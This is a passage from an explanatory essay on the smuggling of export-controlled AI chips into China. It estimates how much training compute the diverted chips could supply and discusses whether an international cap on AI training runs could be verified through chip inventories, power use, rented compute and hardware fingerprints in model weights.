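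This calculation is partly circular. Epoch AI got its total by assuming that about a quarter of diversion becomes known, so comparing the known cases with that total was likely to give something near a quarter. A better test is whether large old cases keep turning up, and one has. Prosecutors charged Lui in autumn 2026, after Epoch AI published its list in April, over server sales made in 2023 and 2024. At $28,400 per chip, those servers held more than 10,000 chips.

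A much larger allegation has not reached court. According to Grunewald, two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which took about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be twice the high total in the table. It isn't clear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases, and the word of two unnamed people is weak evidence for a number that big.

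### Why are the prosecuted cases a biased sample?

The cases show how people got caught, and people who weren't caught may work differently. Agents uncovered the Houston network after a tip, and phone messages are central to the cases against ALX and Zheng. A small group that never wrote anything down would be harder to charge, even if it moved as many chips.

American prosecutors also need someone they can arrest. All the American companies in the table had owners or staff in the United States. Ruei-Tsang Chang, by contrast, worked in Super Micro's Taiwan office and is still a fugitive. A Malaysian company that bought servers made in Taiwan and sold them to a broker in Hong Kong could operate entirely outside the United States. The table does not include the charges Taiwan has brought over a route through Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong.

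Malaysia itself has seized at least one shipment, $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were on their way from one unnamed Asian country to another.

One case also dominates the total. Super Micro makes up three-quarters of the high column, so an average prosecuted case means very little.

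Journalists have found a different group of smugglers. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen said that reporters from The Information had interviewed people in eight H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each network provided evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million. Together these would exceed $800 million, which is close to the low total for all the prosecutions. The interviews took place more than a year before the first conviction.

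Epoch AI lists 12 alleged diversions, six from prosecutions and six from news reports, with no case obviously in both groups. When two separate searches find different cases, there are probably many more that neither found. That inference is weaker here because, as Epoch AI warns, its lists may overlap. For example, a seller whom reporters met in Shenzhen could have been selling chips from a California shipment that prosecutors describe.

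The bias affects which kinds of access are counted, as well as the total. Prosecutors charge people for moving chips without a licence, so lawful rentals don't appear in the cases, however much training they support. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, but a count based only on criminal cases would leave out the rented chips.

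### How much training could the chips do?

The computing in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they work:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each. Dividing by 16 bits gives about 990 trillion operations a second. Utilisation is the share of that top speed that a run achieves in practice, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. For 10,000 H100s working for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

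10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

By the same formula, DeepSeek's V3 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so this run would be nearly eight times as large.

The next table shows how many H100s it would take to reach several training thresholds. The lowest threshold comes from a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above that threshold. The European Union and California use their thresholds to decide which models face extra duties, and neither forbids training above them. The figure for the largest runs of 2025 is a public estimate, and the leading models of late 2026 probably took more compute.

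| Threshold or training run | Operations | H100s needed for 90 days | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.4 megawatts |
| DeepSeek's V3 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 1.6 megawatts |
| EU threshold for "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 4 megawatts |
| California's threshold for a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 41 megawatts |
| Largest runs of 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 162,000 | 200 megawatts |

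Even a small diversion could provide enough computing power to exceed the lowest limit. At $28,400 per chip, the servers that Malaysia seized would have held about 430 chips. If those were H100s, they could perform 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The 1,776 chips that reached China through Hao Global could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ in the same period.

For the largest training runs, the total number of diverted chips matters less than how many one organisation can gather. Together, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate could in theory perform 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, about four times as many as the largest runs of 2025 used. But they are spread among many buyers. One Chinese seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Three hundred H100s could perform just under 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and would need about 27 years to reach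 10²⁶. A government, unlike a private smuggler, could gather scattered chips by ordering their owners to hand them over.

### Would a limit on training survive hidden chips?

BIS uses export controls to try to keep chips out of one country. Under a training limit, every country could own chips, but inspectors would have to know what all the large clusters were doing, including undeclared ones.

A high limit is easier to enforce because only a large cluster could exceed it, and large clusters are easier for inspectors to find. A cluster that could reach 10²⁶ operations in three months would draw about 41 megawatts, and its power supply and cooling equipment would be hard to hide from satellites. Grunewald makes a similar argument about OBON, whose servers would have needed over 100 megawatts when all of Thailand had a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. The argument fails for a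 limit of 10²⁴ operations, because a cluster that could reach it in three months would need about 0.4 megawatts, which a large office building could supply.

The small number of chip makers also helps, because inspectors could count new chips at the factories in Taiwan that make most of them and track each one from there. Chips already sold would be much harder to account for. Epoch AI estimates that its figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of around 22 million. If an inventory missed only 1% of that total, the missing 220,000 could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than the largest training runs of 2025 used.

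To enforce the draft treaty's limit, inspectors would have to notice 325 missing chips, or about one in 68,000. If they relied on random checks alone, they would need to check around 200,000 chips to be 95% sure of picking a missing one. The treaty would also monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, apparently to address this problem, but inspectors would then have to find clusters as small as two ordinary servers in a basement.

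Renting makes inspection harder even when every chip is where it should be. Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build models in data centres there and bring them home (Fortune, 2025). An inventory of the chips would have shown nothing wrong, and there might have been little unusual network traffic. Under a treaty, the country hosting the chips and the country receiving the model could each say that the other was responsible for checking.

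A government's attitude could raise or lower the detection rate. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, which is partly why sellers advertised them and talked to reporters. A secret state project would have no reason to advertise, so outsiders would probably notice less of it. But a treaty could give inspectors a right of entry that BIS agents have never had in China, and a Chinese government that wanted the treaty to work could shut down the open market itself. Epoch AI's 25% figure describes traders hiding from a small foreign agency, so it is a poor guide to either situation.

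### From a missing chip to a responsible state

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sorts ways of checking a treaty into those that need no cooperation from the other country, those that need access for inspectors, and those that need changes to the chips. Satellite images and whistleblowers are in the first group. Inspectors could answer some questions with them more easily than others, and the chip cases suggest a fairly clear order of difficulty.

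Inspectors can tell whether chips are missing if they know how many there should be. For Megaspeed, import figures supplied that number, and the audit produced a gap of 50,000 chips. A year later, no public count has settled whether the gap was real. A treaty would need an agreed starting inventory and a deadline for explaining gaps. Otherwise, an owner could keep claiming that the chips were in another warehouse.

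Investigators may know that chips are missing without knowing where they are. According to Grunewald, Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators that held Megaspeed's servers, but two of the eight said they did not have them. Documents can sometimes locate chips better than inspections can. Chinese financing filings describe banned Nvidia servers in western China that the AI developer Moonshot AI rents from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

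The most promising new evidence of who is training on export-controlled chips comes from the finished models. Training begins from a large set of random numbers, which can differ slightly depending on the generation of chip that produced them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovered traces of these numbers from published weights, then searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, while the companies' earlier models matched the older Hopper generation.

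This reverses the usual problem, because the developer is known but the chips are not. The match shows how the starting values were made. According to the report, this supports but does not prove the claim that the model was also trained on Blackwells. The match can't show whether the chips were in China or in a rented hall in Johor. The method also requires the weights, which a developer breaking a treaty would be unlikely to publish.

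The public evidence is weakest on whether a government was involved. C4ADS found that most of the universities and institutes that bought restricted chips had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, but a university can buy 10 chips without instructions from a ministry. China's customs service recorded the $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, so at least one state body had the import figures. That doesn't show that it knew whether the servers had American licences, or that the state organised the trade.

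A government that chooses not to look for violations leaves little evidence of that choice. A treaty could therefore hold each state responsible for any training above the limit on its territory, or by its companies abroad, whether or not officials knew about it. Inspectors would still have to find the cluster and identify its user, but they would not have to prove what officials knew. Singapore's prosecutors similarly avoided having to prove where servers went by charging the buyers with lying to suppliers.
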